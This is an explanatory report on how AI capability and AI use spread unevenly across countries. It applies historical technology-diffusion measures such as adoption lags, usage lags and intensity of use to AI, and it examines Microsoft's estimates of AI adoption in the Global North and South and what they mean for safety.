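# Cross-country lags between AI capability and deployment, and what they mean for safety

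## What separates having an AI capability from using it?

Technology diffusion is the spread of a new technology, or of the knowledge behind it, to new users and countries. It has seldom been quick or even. Steamships and telephones reached some countries decades before others, and long after they had spread almost everywhere, people in rich countries still used them far more than people in poor ones. Economists have studied these gaps mainly to explain why some countries are so much richer than others. With artificial intelligence (AI), the gaps also matter for safety, because the problems AI raises depend on how many countries can build powerful systems and on whether people are trying out a chatbot at home or using AI to run their hospitals.

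In this report, AI means general-purpose models, which learn patterns from huge collections of text, images and other data and can then do many kinds of tasks, from writing software to answering medical questions. The frontier consists of the most capable models at a given time. The leader, currently the United States, is the country whose developers build those models, and a follower is a country whose developers trail the frontier. A country's people and firms can also trail in using AI, whoever built it, and the causes of that delay mostly differ from those of a delay in building it.

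### From a demonstration to a hospital ward

Suppose a company in the United States trains a model that can identify the likely illness from a patient's notes about as well as an experienced doctor. The model has to pass through five stages before it changes much in Ethiopia's public hospitals. The company shows the ability internally, it releases the model, people in Ethiopia get access to it, some of them use it, and hospitals and ministries come to rely on it in their daily work. Each stage can be delayed for a different reason.

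At first only the company's own staff can use the model, and outsiders may not know that it exists. Sometimes they hear of an ability well before they can try it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that in July 2025 an unreleased, experimental OpenAI model solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal standard. The company largely decides how long this period lasts. Managers may delay release to reduce the cost of running the model, keep its methods from rivals, or finish testing it. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

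Companies can release a model to different degrees. They can offer it through a chat application, where a single doctor can consult it. They can sell access through a programming interface, so that a software supplier can build the model into a hospital's records system. Or they can publish the model for anyone to download, so that the hospital can run it on its own machines and need not send patients' data abroad. Some companies choose a staged release, giving the model to selected users before, or instead of, the general public. A model can therefore count as "released" for months while a hospital in Addis Ababa has no way to get it.

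Whether people in Ethiopia can reach the model depends on law as well as on the company. The developer may decline to serve the country, its home government may forbid the sale, or the Ethiopian authorities may block the service or demand changes to it. Bengio and colleagues list export controls on advanced chips and conflicting national regulations among the barriers that could slow both the development and use of AI. For chatbots, however, this stage has mostly been very short. According to the *World Intellectual Property Report 2026*, published by the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its launch in November 2022, whereas the telegraph and the car took around four decades to spread that far. ChatGPT needed no new infrastructure because the internet was already in place. However, a country counts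 as reached even if only a few people there use the technology.

To use an AI tool, a nurse needs a device, electricity to charge it, a connection, and either a free service or the money for a paid one. WIPO's chapter *How do new technologies diffuse?* notes that competition among providers has kept many AI tools free or cheap, but that limited internet access, too few data centres and a shortage of digital skills still hold back many low-income countries. The quality of connections also varies. In 2023, 12 percent of Africans had access to 5G, the newest generation of mobile network, compared with 74 percent of Europeans.

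Language is another obstacle, because a model can be available to everyone and still work badly for some people. Most training data comes from Western sources, and models do best in English. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday life in the United States but only 12% of questions about Ethiopia. The research in their report predates December 2025, and newer models may well do better, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But a gap that large would matter a good deal to a doctor whose patients describe their symptoms in Amharic and whose diets, work and illnesses the training data barely covers.

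The slowest stage is usually the last, when an institution rearranges its work around the technology. A doctor can ask a chatbot about a hard case after hours without changing much else, but a hospital that wants to use the model for every admission must digitise its records, train its staff, get a regulator's approval and decide who is responsible for a wrong diagnosis. *An Intensive Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Mestieri, 2010) models how heavily a country uses a technology once it has arrived. In the model, use depends on the price and productivity of the goods that embody the technology, and on what each producer must spend to learn to use it. The learning cost is easy to overlook with AI because the software may be free. It is hardest on small and medium-sized firms, which employ about 60% of the world's workers and often lack both technical staff and the money to fit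 AI into their existing systems.

Regulation can slow deployment or speed it up. Approval takes time, but WIPO points out that vehicle inspections, aviation certificates and drug approvals have also helped new products spread by giving people reason to trust them. A health ministry that tests and endorses the diagnostic model might well get it onto more wards than one that leaves each hospital to decide for itself.

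Deployment often trails capability, and the delay varies widely between fields. Bengio and colleagues report that AI coding assistants came into wide use among software developers within one to four years of release. Medical systems that match human accuracy in research settings often need three to five more years for approval, integration into clinics and physician training. Experts disagree about how long such delays will last. Some expect the gaps to close quickly once organisations see real productivity gains and fear losing out to competitors. Others think organisations and regulators take years to adapt, however good the technology is. The two views may partly describe different sectors. A programmer can install an assistant in an afternoon and run its code to see whether it works, but a hospital can't adopt a diagnostic system or check its diagnoses that quickly. If governments expect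 rapid deployment, they may write rules too early, and if they expect slow deployment, their rules may be too weak when the systems arrive.

### Putting numbers on the delay

Most of the vocabulary for measuring these delays comes from work on older technologies by the economist Diego Comin and his co-authors. The simplest measure is the **adoption lag**, the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country. If engineers invent a machine in 1900 and Peru first uses it in 1930, Peru's adoption lag is 30 years. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) estimated an average lag of 45 years across 15 technologies and 166 countries, whereas ChatGPT's lag was a matter of days in most countries.

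Economists use the term **intensity of use** for how much a country uses a technology once it has it, usually relative to rich countries. An adoption lag doesn't capture this because it only measures how long the technology took to arrive. Older studies mostly counted adopters, which Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *Technology Diffusion*, explain can be misleading because a firm counts as an adopter whether one of its workers uses the technology or all of them do. They propose measuring quantities for the whole country instead. For example, the number of credit card transactions per person equals the share of people who hold a card multiplied by the average number of transactions per cardholder, so it reflects both how many people use cards and how much they use them. Counting adopters poses the same problem for AI, since a survey may count both someone who asked a chatbot one question last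 month and someone who works with it all day as "users".

Computers in Vietnam illustrate the difference between when a technology arrives and how intensively a country uses it. In *If Technology has Arrived Everywhere, why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2014) plotted the number of computers relative to the size of the economy, on a logarithmic scale, for Vietnam and the United States. The two curves have much the same shape, but the Vietnamese one lies 11 years to the right, reflecting later arrival. It also lies 1.6 units lower, reflecting lower intensity. If the logarithms are natural, these estimates imply that Vietnam was heading for about a fifth as many computers as the United States, relative to the size of its economy.

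A fivefold gap in computer use is hard to compare with a threefold gap in electricity use, so *World Technology Usage Lags* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) converts such gaps into years. The **usage lag** is the number of years since the leading country last used a technology as much as another country does today. In 2002 Spain had about as many personal computers per person as the United States had in 1989, so its usage lag was 13 years. If a country has usage level *X* in year *t*, and the United States last had level *X* in year *τ*, the lag is *t* − *τ*. Where no American figure matches exactly, Comin and colleagues draw a straight line between the two nearest observations. In an invented example, if the United States had 20 computers per 100 people in 1988 and 24 in 1990, the line reaches 23 in the middle of 1989, so a country with 23 in the middle of 2002 is 13 years behind.

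The method needs a long historical record for only one country, but it assumes that this country is the heaviest user. That assumption fails for mobile phones. The United States was not the world leader in 2002, so many countries show a lag of zero. Applying the measure to AI requires checking which country uses AI most, which may not be the country that builds the best models.

For builders, the relevant measure is the **capability lag**, the number of months since the world's best model performed as well as a follower's best model does today. If a follower country's best model scores in December what the world's best model scored in May, the lag is seven months. This comparison depends on the quality of the tests. Bengio and colleagues warn of an "evaluation gap", meaning that models often do better on standard tests than in real work, and some have probably seen the test questions in training.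 Two models with the same score can therefore differ in how useful they are to a hospital.

The **deployment lag** is the time between the demonstration of an AI capability and its routine use in a particular country. If the American company demonstrates its diagnostic model in 2026 and most Ethiopian hospitals use it routinely by 2033, Ethiopia's deployment lag is seven years. The lag covers all five stages and is the hardest of these quantities to measure, because someone has to decide what counts as "routine". Researchers also measure it from different starting points. The figure of one to four years for coding assistants is measured from their release, while the figure of three to five years for medical systems is measured from good research results, so the two are not exactly comparable.

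### Two countries that trail in opposite ways

A country's lag in AI capability can differ from its lag in AI use. Imagine two countries, Arvia and Belmora. Arvia has several strong AI companies, and its best model matches the frontier of four months ago. But only one Arvian adult in ten uses AI in a normal week, a level the heaviest-using country passed three years ago. The health ministry forbids AI in clinics, and most firms have not gone beyond small trials. Belmora has no AI developers. Half of its adults use foreign models every week, a level the heaviest-using country reached six months ago, and its tax office uses these models to answer letters.

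| | Capability lag | Usage lag |
|---|---|---|
| Arvia | 4 months | 3 years |
| Belmora | No model of its own to compare | 6 months |

Arvia is far ahead of Belmora in developing AI models but two and a half years behind in using them. Belmora depends on suppliers it does not control, so a decision by a foreign company or government could take AI out of its tax office overnight. Arvia does not face that risk, but a better model will do little for its patients while the ban on AI in clinics stands.

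### What followers can get hold of

Belmora could protect itself in part with **open-weight models**, whose weights (the trained numbers that determine how a model turns a question into an answer) anyone can download and run. Once a developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall them, and users can remove the safeguards. A country that wants to build its own models can save work through **distillation**, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples, but the method needs an existing model to learn from, so it cannot advance the frontier by itself.

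Every developer also needs **computing power** (often called "compute"), which consists of specialised chips and the data centres and software that go with them. Training a leading model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips for weeks or months, and serving its users afterwards takes additional computing power.

Intellectual property law affects what a follower may copy. A **patent** gives an inventor exclusive rights to an invention for a limited time, in return for publishing how it works. **Copyright** gives creators control over the use, copying and distribution of their original works, which matters for AI because developers train models on text and images that other people made. A **trade secret** is valuable information that a company keeps confidential, as many AI developers do with their training methods. According to WIPO, exclusive rights encourage firms to invest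 in new ideas but can also restrict other people's access to the results.

The uneven spread of AI can affect safety in three ways. The first is competitive pressure. A developer whose rival is two months behind may feel less free to delay a release for testing than one with a two-year lead. The second is the spread of safety practices, such as tests for dangerous abilities and filters on a model's answers. A company that hosts its own model can keep those filters in place for users in every country, but it loses that control when it publishes the weights. The third is regulatory reach, the power of one country's rules over companies and conduct outside its borders. This matters most to places like Belmora, where nearly everyone uses AI and all of it comes from abroad.

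## How long did earlier technologies take to reach other countries?

Over the past two centuries, new technologies took about four decades on average to reach other countries, but the delay has shrunk to a few years for recent inventions. Differences in how heavily countries use a technology have been more persistent, and they grew for most of the period.

Records rarely give a reliable date for a technology's arrival, and the first telephone in a country might have had little effect for years. Economists therefore estimate adoption lags from later statistics on how much of a technology each country used. Comin and Hobijn developed this method, and Comin and Mestieri extended it to intensity of use in a 2018 study.

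### Two delays in one curve

The method needs yearly figures for a whole country, such as the tonnage of its steamships or the electricity it produces. Most come from the Cross-country Historical Adoption of Technology (CHAT) data set, which covers 104 technologies in more than 150 countries over 200 years. Comin and his co-authors plot the logarithm of each figure against time, so a doubling is the same height on the chart whether a country goes from 10 telephones to 20 or from one million to two million. The curves climb steeply at first and then grow more steadily. For any one technology, they have much the same shape across countries. Kenya's electricity curve, for example, looks like the American one shifted to the right and down.

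As with Vietnam's computers, the sideways shift gives the adoption lag and the downward shift gives the intensity of use. Comin and Mestieri describe the curve with an equation that, in simpler letters, is

*y* = *a* + *gt* + *k* ln(*t* − *τ* − *D*) + *e*

Here *y* is the logarithm of how much of the technology a country uses in year *t*, and *τ* is the year of invention. *D* is the country's adoption lag, so *t* − *τ* − *D* is the number of years since the technology arrived. The number *a* captures intensity by shifting the whole curve up or down. Steady long-run growth is *g*, *k* sets how strongly the curve bends, and *e* is the error term. Each country has its own *a* and *D* for each technology, while *g* and *k* are the same everywhere.

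The curve bends because a technology keeps appearing in new versions, and each adds less than the one before. A new kind of steamship adds a lot when a country has only two or three kinds, because it can do jobs the others do badly, but it adds little when the country already has fifty. In the equation, the logarithm adds roughly *k* divided by the years since arrival to each year's growth, an amount that shrinks over time.

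Suppose engineers invent a machine in 1900, *k* equals 1, and the machine reaches one country after 10 years and another after 40. By 1960 the first country has had it for 50 years, so the logarithm adds about 2 percentage points to the yearly growth in its use. The second has had it for 20 years, so it gets about 5. An economist who knows *k* can therefore work out the arrival date from how fast growth is slowing. A late start also lowers the level of use, but this effect fades. If nothing else differs, the first country uses 2.5 times as much as the second in 1960 (50 divided by 20) but only 1.25 times as much in 2060 (150 divided by 120). The effect of a low *a* does not fade, so if the second country's *a* is 0.7 lower, it will use about half as much every year as it otherwise would.

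The economists first fit the curve to the countries with the longest and most reliable records. Comin and Hobijn used the United States alone, and Comin and Mestieri used the United States, Britain and France. This fit gives them *g* and *k*, which they hold fixed while finding the *a* and *D* that best fit each of the other countries. The full equation also allows for income, because richer countries buy more of most things, and for wages, which affect the cost of producing with the technology. The economists then discard estimates that are too uncertain or that put a technology's arrival well before its invention. To express intensity as a percentage, they compare each country with the average of 17 rich, mostly Western ones.

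In a 2008 draft of their study, for example, Comin and Hobijn date steam and motor ships from an American patent of 1788. They estimate that the ships arrived in the United States in 1813 (a lag of 25 years), Argentina in 1868 (80 years), Japan in 1901 (113 years) and Nigeria in 1959 (171 years). Japan had more tonnage than Argentina, but its tonnage curve was steeper, which in the model indicates a later start.

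Japan already had a few steamships in the 1850s. An adoption lag is estimated from the starting date that best explains the path adoption later followed in a country, not from the date of the first machine. A handful of early ships hardly affects that path.

The method depends heavily on the assumption that the curve bends the same way in every country. When Comin and Mestieri let the bend vary, it was statistically indistinguishable from the common one in 94% of cases, and the long-run trends in lags and intensity remained. This is reassuring, although noisy data can also hide real differences.

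### Why the S-curve does not fit

Most accounts of diffusion use an S-shaped curve. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches traced the spread of hybrid corn across American states and found that its share of corn acreage rose slowly, then quickly, and then levelled off. Later researchers found the same pattern among doctors prescribing a new antibiotic and factories buying new machines. Three numbers describe the curve: its ceiling, its speed of climb and its position in time. The curve suits shares because a share can't exceed 100%.

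Quantities have no such limit, since a family with one car can buy a second and a bank can keep installing cash machines. Comin and Mestieri report a test of 3,921 technology-country pairs in which the S-curve did not fit well in 53% of cases. In more than a thousand cases the ceiling kept rising, as it did for cars, personal computers and cash machines. In Tanzania the population grew faster than the number of cars, so cars per person fell and the fitted curve sloped downward, even though no better technology was replacing the car. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006) also concluded, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, that technologies do not follow an S-curve when the measure includes how intensively they are used.

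An S-curve that counts adopters can make diffusion look nearly complete when most of the growth in use is still ahead. For example, nine in ten firms may have adopted a technology, but most of them may use it for only one task.

### About four decades on average

Comin and Hobijn's 15 technologies gave an average lag of 45 years. With 25 technologies and 139 countries, Comin and Mestieri got 42 years. In 2026 Carsten Fink, Maria de las Mercedes Menéndez and Julio Raffo, economists at WIPO, extended the work to 31 technologies, again in 139 countries. They added electric cars, solar and wind power, and three generations of mobile network (2G, 3G and 4G), and their average is 41 years. Six of their estimates show how far the lag has fallen:

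| Technology | Invention date used | Average adoption lag (years) | Range for the middle 80% of countries (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph | 1835 | 51 | 9 to 91 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 19 to 71 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 12 to 66 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 11 to 17 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 1 to 9 |
| 4G | 2009 | 2 | −1 to 4 |

The gap between early and late adopters has also narrowed, from more than 80 years for the telegraph to six years for personal computers. The negative figure for 4G is an estimation error. The economists keep any estimate that puts a technology's arrival no more than ten years before its invention, which is a very generous margin for a technology with an average lag of two years.

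Comin and Hobijn found that the lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later the technology was invented. This trend was almost as steep before 1950 as after it, so neither digital technology nor post-war globalisation can have started the decline.

All these lags depend on the starting year chosen. The WIPO economists date the electric car from a General Motors prototype of 1973 and get an average lag of 37 years, which puts its arrival around 2010. Dating the modern electric car from 2008 would give a lag of two years with the same sales data. Their starting date for the internet implies that the average country got it in 1989, several years before web browsers existed. The choice matters even more for AI in relative terms. ChatGPT's lag is close to zero if measured from its launch in 2022, but about five years if measured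 from 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer, the network design that ChatGPT uses.

Only 1,275 of the 2,233 combinations of a technology and a country, or 57%, passed the economists' own quality test by giving a lag that was both plausible and reasonably precise. Nearly all the estimates for synthetic fibres passed, but only 20 of 117 did for fertiliser and 23 of 110 for 2G. Comin and Hobijn give several reasons for the failures, including data that start long after the technology arrived, when the curve has already flattened, and decolonisation or civil war, which disrupted the usual path in some African countries. They also suspect that the remaining estimates make poor countries look quicker than they were, because data for those countries often leave out older technologies, which spread slowly. The 41-year average is therefore only a rough guide to the delay, and it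 may be too low for the poorest countries.

The WIPO paper's abstract gives an average lag of 15 years for technologies invented after 2000, a figure best ignored because it conflicts with the paper's own table. The sample contains only two such technologies, 3G and 4G, and the table lists their lags as 7 and 2 years.

### Which technology, and which country?

Lags have depended more on the technology than on the country. In the WIPO estimates, differences between technologies account for 44% of the variation in lags and differences between countries for 14%. Another 14% can't be divided between the two, because the sample covers different technologies in different countries. The remaining 28% is unexplained, although the paper's text wrongly describes it as this overlap. Comin and Hobijn's draft gives a similar split, with 54% for technologies and 18% for countries.

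A country's position can also change within a few decades. Japan adopted steamships about as late as Latin America did, but it caught up with other industrial countries after the Meiji Restoration, the political revolution of the 1860s. It adopted the basic oxygen furnace, a steelmaking process that dates from 1950, five years ahead of them. Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan often adopted older technologies later than sub-Saharan Africa did, yet they took up inventions from after 1950 about as fast as rich countries. Latin America went from faster than average before 1950 to slower than average afterwards. Comin and Hobijn point out that Japan and the other four Asian economies grew rapidly at the same time as their lags fell. The timing alone doesn't show whether the technology caused the growth or growth paid for the technology.

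### After the technology arrived

A technology could arrive in a country early and still be little used decades later. By the WIPO estimates, the car had reached the average country by the mid-1920s. Yet in 1970, according to Comin and colleagues, 32 of 112 countries had no more cars per person than the United States had in 1908, when the Model T went on sale. Some countries produced too little electricity in 1970 to keep one 60-watt bulb lit per person. Around 2000, a third of countries used personal computers less than Americans had in 1981, the year IBM introduced its first one.

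These comparisons cover ten technologies in 185 countries. They measure usage lags by matching a country's usage figure to an earlier American one, so they do not depend on how an adoption curve bends. Their main limit is the length of the American record, because the method can give only a minimum lag when a country's usage is below every recorded American figure.

Usage lags also tend to persist from one technology to the next. Countries far behind in electricity in 1950 were mostly far behind in personal computers in 2002, and countries with few telephones in 1960 mostly had few mobile phones in 2000. South Korea and Singapore were exceptions. South Korea was 48 years behind the United States in electricity in 1950 but only two years behind in computers in 2002, and Singapore's lag fell from 42 years to zero.

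Comin and Mestieri's best-known finding is that adoption lags converged over two centuries while intensity of use diverged. In an earlier version of their study, they illustrate this by comparing steam and motor ships in Indonesia with computers in Vietnam. The ships reached Indonesia 131 years later than Britain, while the lag for computers in Vietnam was 11 years. But the gap in intensity of use, measured in logarithms, was smaller for the ships, at 0.9 compared with 1.6 for the computers. If the logarithms are natural, Indonesia was heading for about 40% of the British level of shipping relative to the size of its economy, twice the share that Vietnam was heading for in computing.

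Across the whole sample, poorer countries came closer to Western ones in how soon they adopted newer technologies, but fell further behind in how intensively they used them. For each year later that a technology was invented, its adoption lag was about 1.1% shorter in poorer countries and 0.8% shorter in Western ones, while poorer countries' intensity of use relative to Western countries was about 0.5% lower. On Comin and Mestieri's fitted line, poorer countries would use a technology from 1830 about 52% as intensively as Western countries, and one from 1980 about 25% as intensively. The WIPO estimates for technologies from before 1990 imply a smaller fall, from about 50% to 33%.

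Comin and colleagues found that, within a typical technology, differences between countries shrank by about 4% a year. This is consistent with the previous result. Once a technology has arrived everywhere, late starters grow faster for a while and close part of the gap, like the second country in the machine example. They do not close the part that comes from a low *a*, and that part has been larger for newer technologies.

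The average intensity gap is probably wider than usually reported. The WIPO economists put developing economies at 53% of the rich-country level, and Comin and Mestieri put non-Western countries at 47%. Both averages appear to include the rich countries, whose average gap is zero by construction. Excluding them lowers the WIPO figure to about 43% and Comin and Mestieri's to about 36%.

### How much of the income gap does this explain?

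Comin and Mestieri argue that these patterns account for most of the widening gap between rich and poor nations. They put their estimates into a model of economic growth in which a country's productivity depends on how new its technologies are and how heavily it uses them. In the model, which runs to 2000, technology starts to improve faster in 1765, the year they assign to James Watt's steam engine. Western and other countries differ only in how long they take to adopt new technologies and how heavily they use them.

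In the simulation, the ratio of Western to non-Western income per person grows by a factor of 2.95 between 1820 and 2000. The actual factor was about 3.9. The claim that technology accounts for 75% of the divergence comes from dividing 2.95 by 3.9.

Long lags explain about half of the divergence in income in the nineteenth century, because industrial technology raised growth in the West from about 1830 and elsewhere only from about 1870. In the twentieth century, shrinking lags would have helped poorer countries catch up, but a widening gap in how intensively countries used technology more than offset this. By the model's estimate, if intensity of use had stayed at its pre-industrial levels, the income ratio between the West and other countries would have been almost the same in 2000 as in 1820.

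The 75% figure depends on the model's assumptions. In the 2013 version, Comin and Mestieri put the share at 80%, and at 67% when they allowed spending on technology to rise more than in proportion to income. More seriously, the model takes lags and intensity as given rather than explaining them. Bad roads or heavy taxes could keep both machine use and incomes low, and poverty itself limits what people can buy. Comin and Mestieri adjust for income, but the adjustment depends on how they assume demand responds to it. The simulation therefore supports the view that technology use and income moved together closely enough for one to explain much of the other, but it doesn't show that a poor country would have closed three-quarters of the gap by importing more machines.

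Other studies estimate how much of the income difference between countries at a single point in time comes from technology. Comin and Hobijn attribute at least 25% of it to adoption lags, and Comin and Mestieri (2010) attribute 44% to intensity of use. These shares come from separate models, so they should not be added together.

### Did mobile networks reverse the pattern?

Mobile networks are the best evidence that the intensity gap can close. The WIPO economists estimate intensity in developing economies at 110% of the rich-country level for 2G, 98% for 3G and 135% for 4G, compared with 28% for landline telephones. They see this as leapfrogging, in which countries skip an older technology and go straight to its successor. Many places that never had many landlines built mobile masts instead.

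However, the figures for 2G, 3G and 4G measure how many people live within reach of a signal, including those who can't afford a phone. The older series for mobile phones themselves, which counts from 1973, gives an intensity of 43%, higher than for landlines but far below parity. The network figures are good evidence that poorer countries built coverage quickly, but much weaker evidence that people there used it as much as people in rich countries did.

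The statistical trend has the same weakness. For technologies invented after 1990, the WIPO economists find that intensity of use in developing economies, relative to rich ones, rises by 1.2% with each later year of invention, which reverses the earlier decline. But the only technologies in this group are 2G, 3G and 4G, and a second version of the calculation gives a rise of about 0.4%. If the steeper trend held for technologies invented in 2022, developing economies would use them about one and a half times as intensively as rich ones. Three generations of phone network are too little evidence to expect that of AI.

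### From the old trend to ChatGPT

The WIPO estimates also allow a rough prediction of how long a technology from 2022 should take to arrive. The economists fit a straight line to the logarithm of the lag:

ln(lag) = *c* + *s* × (year of invention − 1820)

For developing economies, *c* is 4.538 and *s* is −0.0122. The year 2022 is 202 years after 1820, so the logarithm of the lag is 4.538 − 0.0122 × 202, or about 2.07, which gives a lag of about 8 years.

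The same calculation gives 10 years for rich countries. Lags fell faster in developing economies, so the two fitted lines cross around 1980, and after that the long-run trend is a poor guide to which group gets new technologies first. It implies that new technologies now reach rich countries last, which nothing in the data for recent technologies suggests.

A separate line for post-1990 technologies falls much more steeply. It predicts a lag of about 1.7 years for developing economies and about one year for rich ones. On this line, lags are still falling everywhere, but they are falling proportionally faster in rich countries. That fits poorly with the summary of WIPO's report, which states that "virtually all newer technologies demonstrate converging adoption lags" between the two groups. WIPO's press release also describes rapid convergence in both speed and use.

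The long-run narrowing of lags is well supported, but the evidence is too thin to show what has happened since 1990. The post-1990 line again depends on the three mobile networks, and for rich countries it uses only 12 observations. The uncertainty around the rich countries' slope is more than twice the difference between the two slopes, so the apparent divergence could easily be chance, and the economists advise caution about it. The same lack of data undermines a confident claim of convergence.

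ChatGPT spread faster than even the steeper trend line implied, gaining users in nearly every country within days. But the electricity and computers it relied on had taken decades to reach some places.

The comparison also mixes two measurements. The lags in the table are based on starting dates that economists infer from years of data on national use, whereas the figure for ChatGPT records its first users. Counting from first users, steamships reached Japan in the 1850s rather than 1901. A comparable estimate for ChatGPT would need several years of data on how much each country uses it, enough for the usage curves to start bending.

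The date of first use has become a poor way to compare countries. The telegraph took 9 years to reach some countries and 91 to reach others, so its arrival date was a good guide to who could benefit from it. But the date reveals almost nothing about that if nearly every country gets a technology in the same week. WIPO's economists report that the United States produced more than 70% of ChatGPT's traffic at launch and about 25% a month later, and only measures of use can show differences that large.

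## How unevenly is AI used across countries today?

Microsoft, which publishes the broadest comparison of countries, estimates that nearly one in five people aged 15 to 64 worldwide used generative AI (the kind that produces text, images or code) in the second quarter of 2026. The share was 28.8% in the Global North (the rich industrial countries) and 16.2% in the Global South, which includes most of Africa and Latin America and the developing parts of Asia. The Thai news site RYT9 reported in September 2026 that the United Arab Emirates ranked first in Microsoft's figures with 73.3%, followed by Singapore with 64.3%. No other country reached 50%, and Thailand was at 13.4%.

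Most AI users nevertheless live in the Global South. The worldwide rate of AI use among working-age people, 18.8%, is about a fifth of the way from the South's rate to the North's, which implies that about a fifth of working-age people live in the North. The South has the other four-fifths, so it has about two-thirds of all users despite its lower rate.

### How Microsoft counts users

Microsoft sees only part of what people do with AI and estimates the rest, using a method described in *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Microsoft starts with Windows computers whose owners agree to share usage data, leaves out people with less than 90 minutes of use in a month, and finds what share of the rest visited services such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. It multiplies this share by an estimate of how many working-age people have a computer or tablet. It then adds phone users,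 based on each country's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic, and subtracts people it would otherwise count twice.

Suppose half the people in a country have a computer and 40% of computer users use AI, so 20% of the population uses AI on a computer. If mobile traffic is 1.5 times desktop traffic, the method estimates that 30% of the population uses AI on a phone. It treats the two groups as independent, which means 6% of people (20% of 30%) would be in both and the total would be 44% (20% plus 30%, minus the 6% counted twice). But people who use AI on a computer probably also use it on their phones. If all of them did, the total would be only 30%. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that the overlap is probably larger than they assume.

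The phone estimate matters most in poor countries, where few people own computers. It depends on the assumption that AI use divides between phones and computers the same way as other web use, which Misra and colleagues admit is hard to check. They also rescale computer ownership so that no country falls below 10%, because lower values would give what they consider unrealistically low estimates of AI use. The 10% floor may be sensible, but the measured gap between rich and poor countries depends partly on that choice.

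Two further adjustments blur the differences between countries. Where unusually few people share their data, as in parts of Europe, the researchers mix the country's figure with the world average. If a country's sharing rate is half the average rate, they give the two figures equal weight, so a raw figure of 40% becomes 30% when the world average is 20%. Where they have too little data for a country, they use a regional figure. Ethiopia's 6.4% in the first half of 2025 is an average for eight East African countries, so it can't show whether Ethiopians use AI more or less than Tanzanians do.

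These problems affect the level of each estimate more than its trend. If Microsoft makes the same adjustments every quarter, a measured rise within one country is more reliable than a difference of a few points between two countries.

### Is the gap widening?

The table combines figures from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) with those RYT9 reported for the following quarter.

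| Period | Global North | Global South | North minus South (percentage points) | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap in AI adoption between the Global North and South grew by more than a quarter in percentage points in about a year, while the ratio hardly changed. The North's share rose by 26% over that period and the South's by 24%. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) describes a "widening digital divide" and states that adoption grew almost twice as fast in the North in the second half of 2025. That is correct in percentage points, since the North gained 1.8 and the South 1.0, but each group's share grew by about 8% from its starting level.

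Both descriptions are fair because they address different questions. The South now has about 13 fewer AI users per 100 working-age people than the North, up from 10. That gap is relevant to who is missing out, while growth rates, which are nearly equal, are the better measure of whether AI is catching on more slowly in the South.

The widening gap is also weak evidence about whether the South will eventually catch up. The share of a population using a technology tends to follow an S-curve. If two countries follow the same S-curve a few years apart, the gap between them widens while the leader is climbing fast and closes once the leader levels off. At this stage, we would expect the gap in percentage points to grow even if the South were going to catch up completely.

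The South is roughly two years behind the North. The North had already passed 16.2% when Microsoft's series began, so the date it reached that level has to be estimated. Extrapolating back at its recent growth of about six percentage points a year gives spring 2024, while a straight line from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 gives autumn 2024. The lag is much shorter than the several decades for electricity or cars, but the technology had been public for only three and a half years, so two years is more than half the longest lag possible.

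### Internet access and language

Richer countries generally use AI more. Misra and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.83 between income per person and AI use (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). Much of the difference comes from internet access. In Pakistan, about 10% of working-age people used AI in the first half of 2025, but 33% of those with internet access did. In the 15 countries with the least internet access for which Microsoft had separate estimates, AI use averaged 9% of the population, compared with 17% elsewhere. Among people online, it averaged 23%, compared with 20% elsewhere. Misra and colleagues conclude that the main barrier in these countries is access, not a lack of demand.

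That conclusion is too strong for the Global South as a whole. People who are online in a poor country are probably younger, richer and more urban than those who are not, so those who get connected next may be less keen on AI. Some of the figures for AI use among people online are also unreliable. In the full table, AI use among Burundi's internet users is 55%, above France's 45%, because the figure is a regional average divided by Burundi's very small online population.

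In Microsoft's figures for early 2026, about 90% of people in the North and 66% in the South were online. Dividing AI use by these shares implies that 31% of internet users in the North and 23% in the South used AI. If the South had the North's level of internet access and 23% of its internet users still used AI, the share of its population using AI would rise from 15.4% to about 21%. That would close a little under half of the gap with the North. The rest comes from lower use among people who are already online.

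Language is one likely reason. In South Korea, where nearly everyone was already online, AI use rose from 25.9% in the first half of 2025 to 40.6% a year later, moving the country from 25th place to 12th. Microsoft attributes the early part of this rise to government policy, a craze for turning photographs into Studio Ghibli-style cartoons, and AI models' improved Korean. On South Korea's university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. Japan's AI use also rose by about a third between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, after models improved similarly in Japanese.

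The timing fits, but the three causes in South Korea overlapped, and the same models improved in other languages too. Better language support is also likely to help less in countries where people lack an internet connection. Still, the Korean case shows that a country's AI use can change quickly once the infrastructure is in place.

### What the usage data leave out

Like other counts of adopters, Microsoft's measure doesn't show how much each person uses AI. AI companies can measure the amount of use more directly, but only for their own products.

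Anthropic, which makes Claude, publishes an index that compares each country's share of Claude use with its share of the world's working-age population. The index rises by about 0.7% for each 1% increase in income per person. At that rate, a country with a tenth of another's income per person would use Claude about a fifth as much per person (0.1^0.7 ≈ 0.2). In January 2026 Anthropic reported no sign that low-use countries were catching up. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reported in the same month that the use of advanced features differed threefold between countries. Counting users therefore probably understates how unevenly countries use AI.

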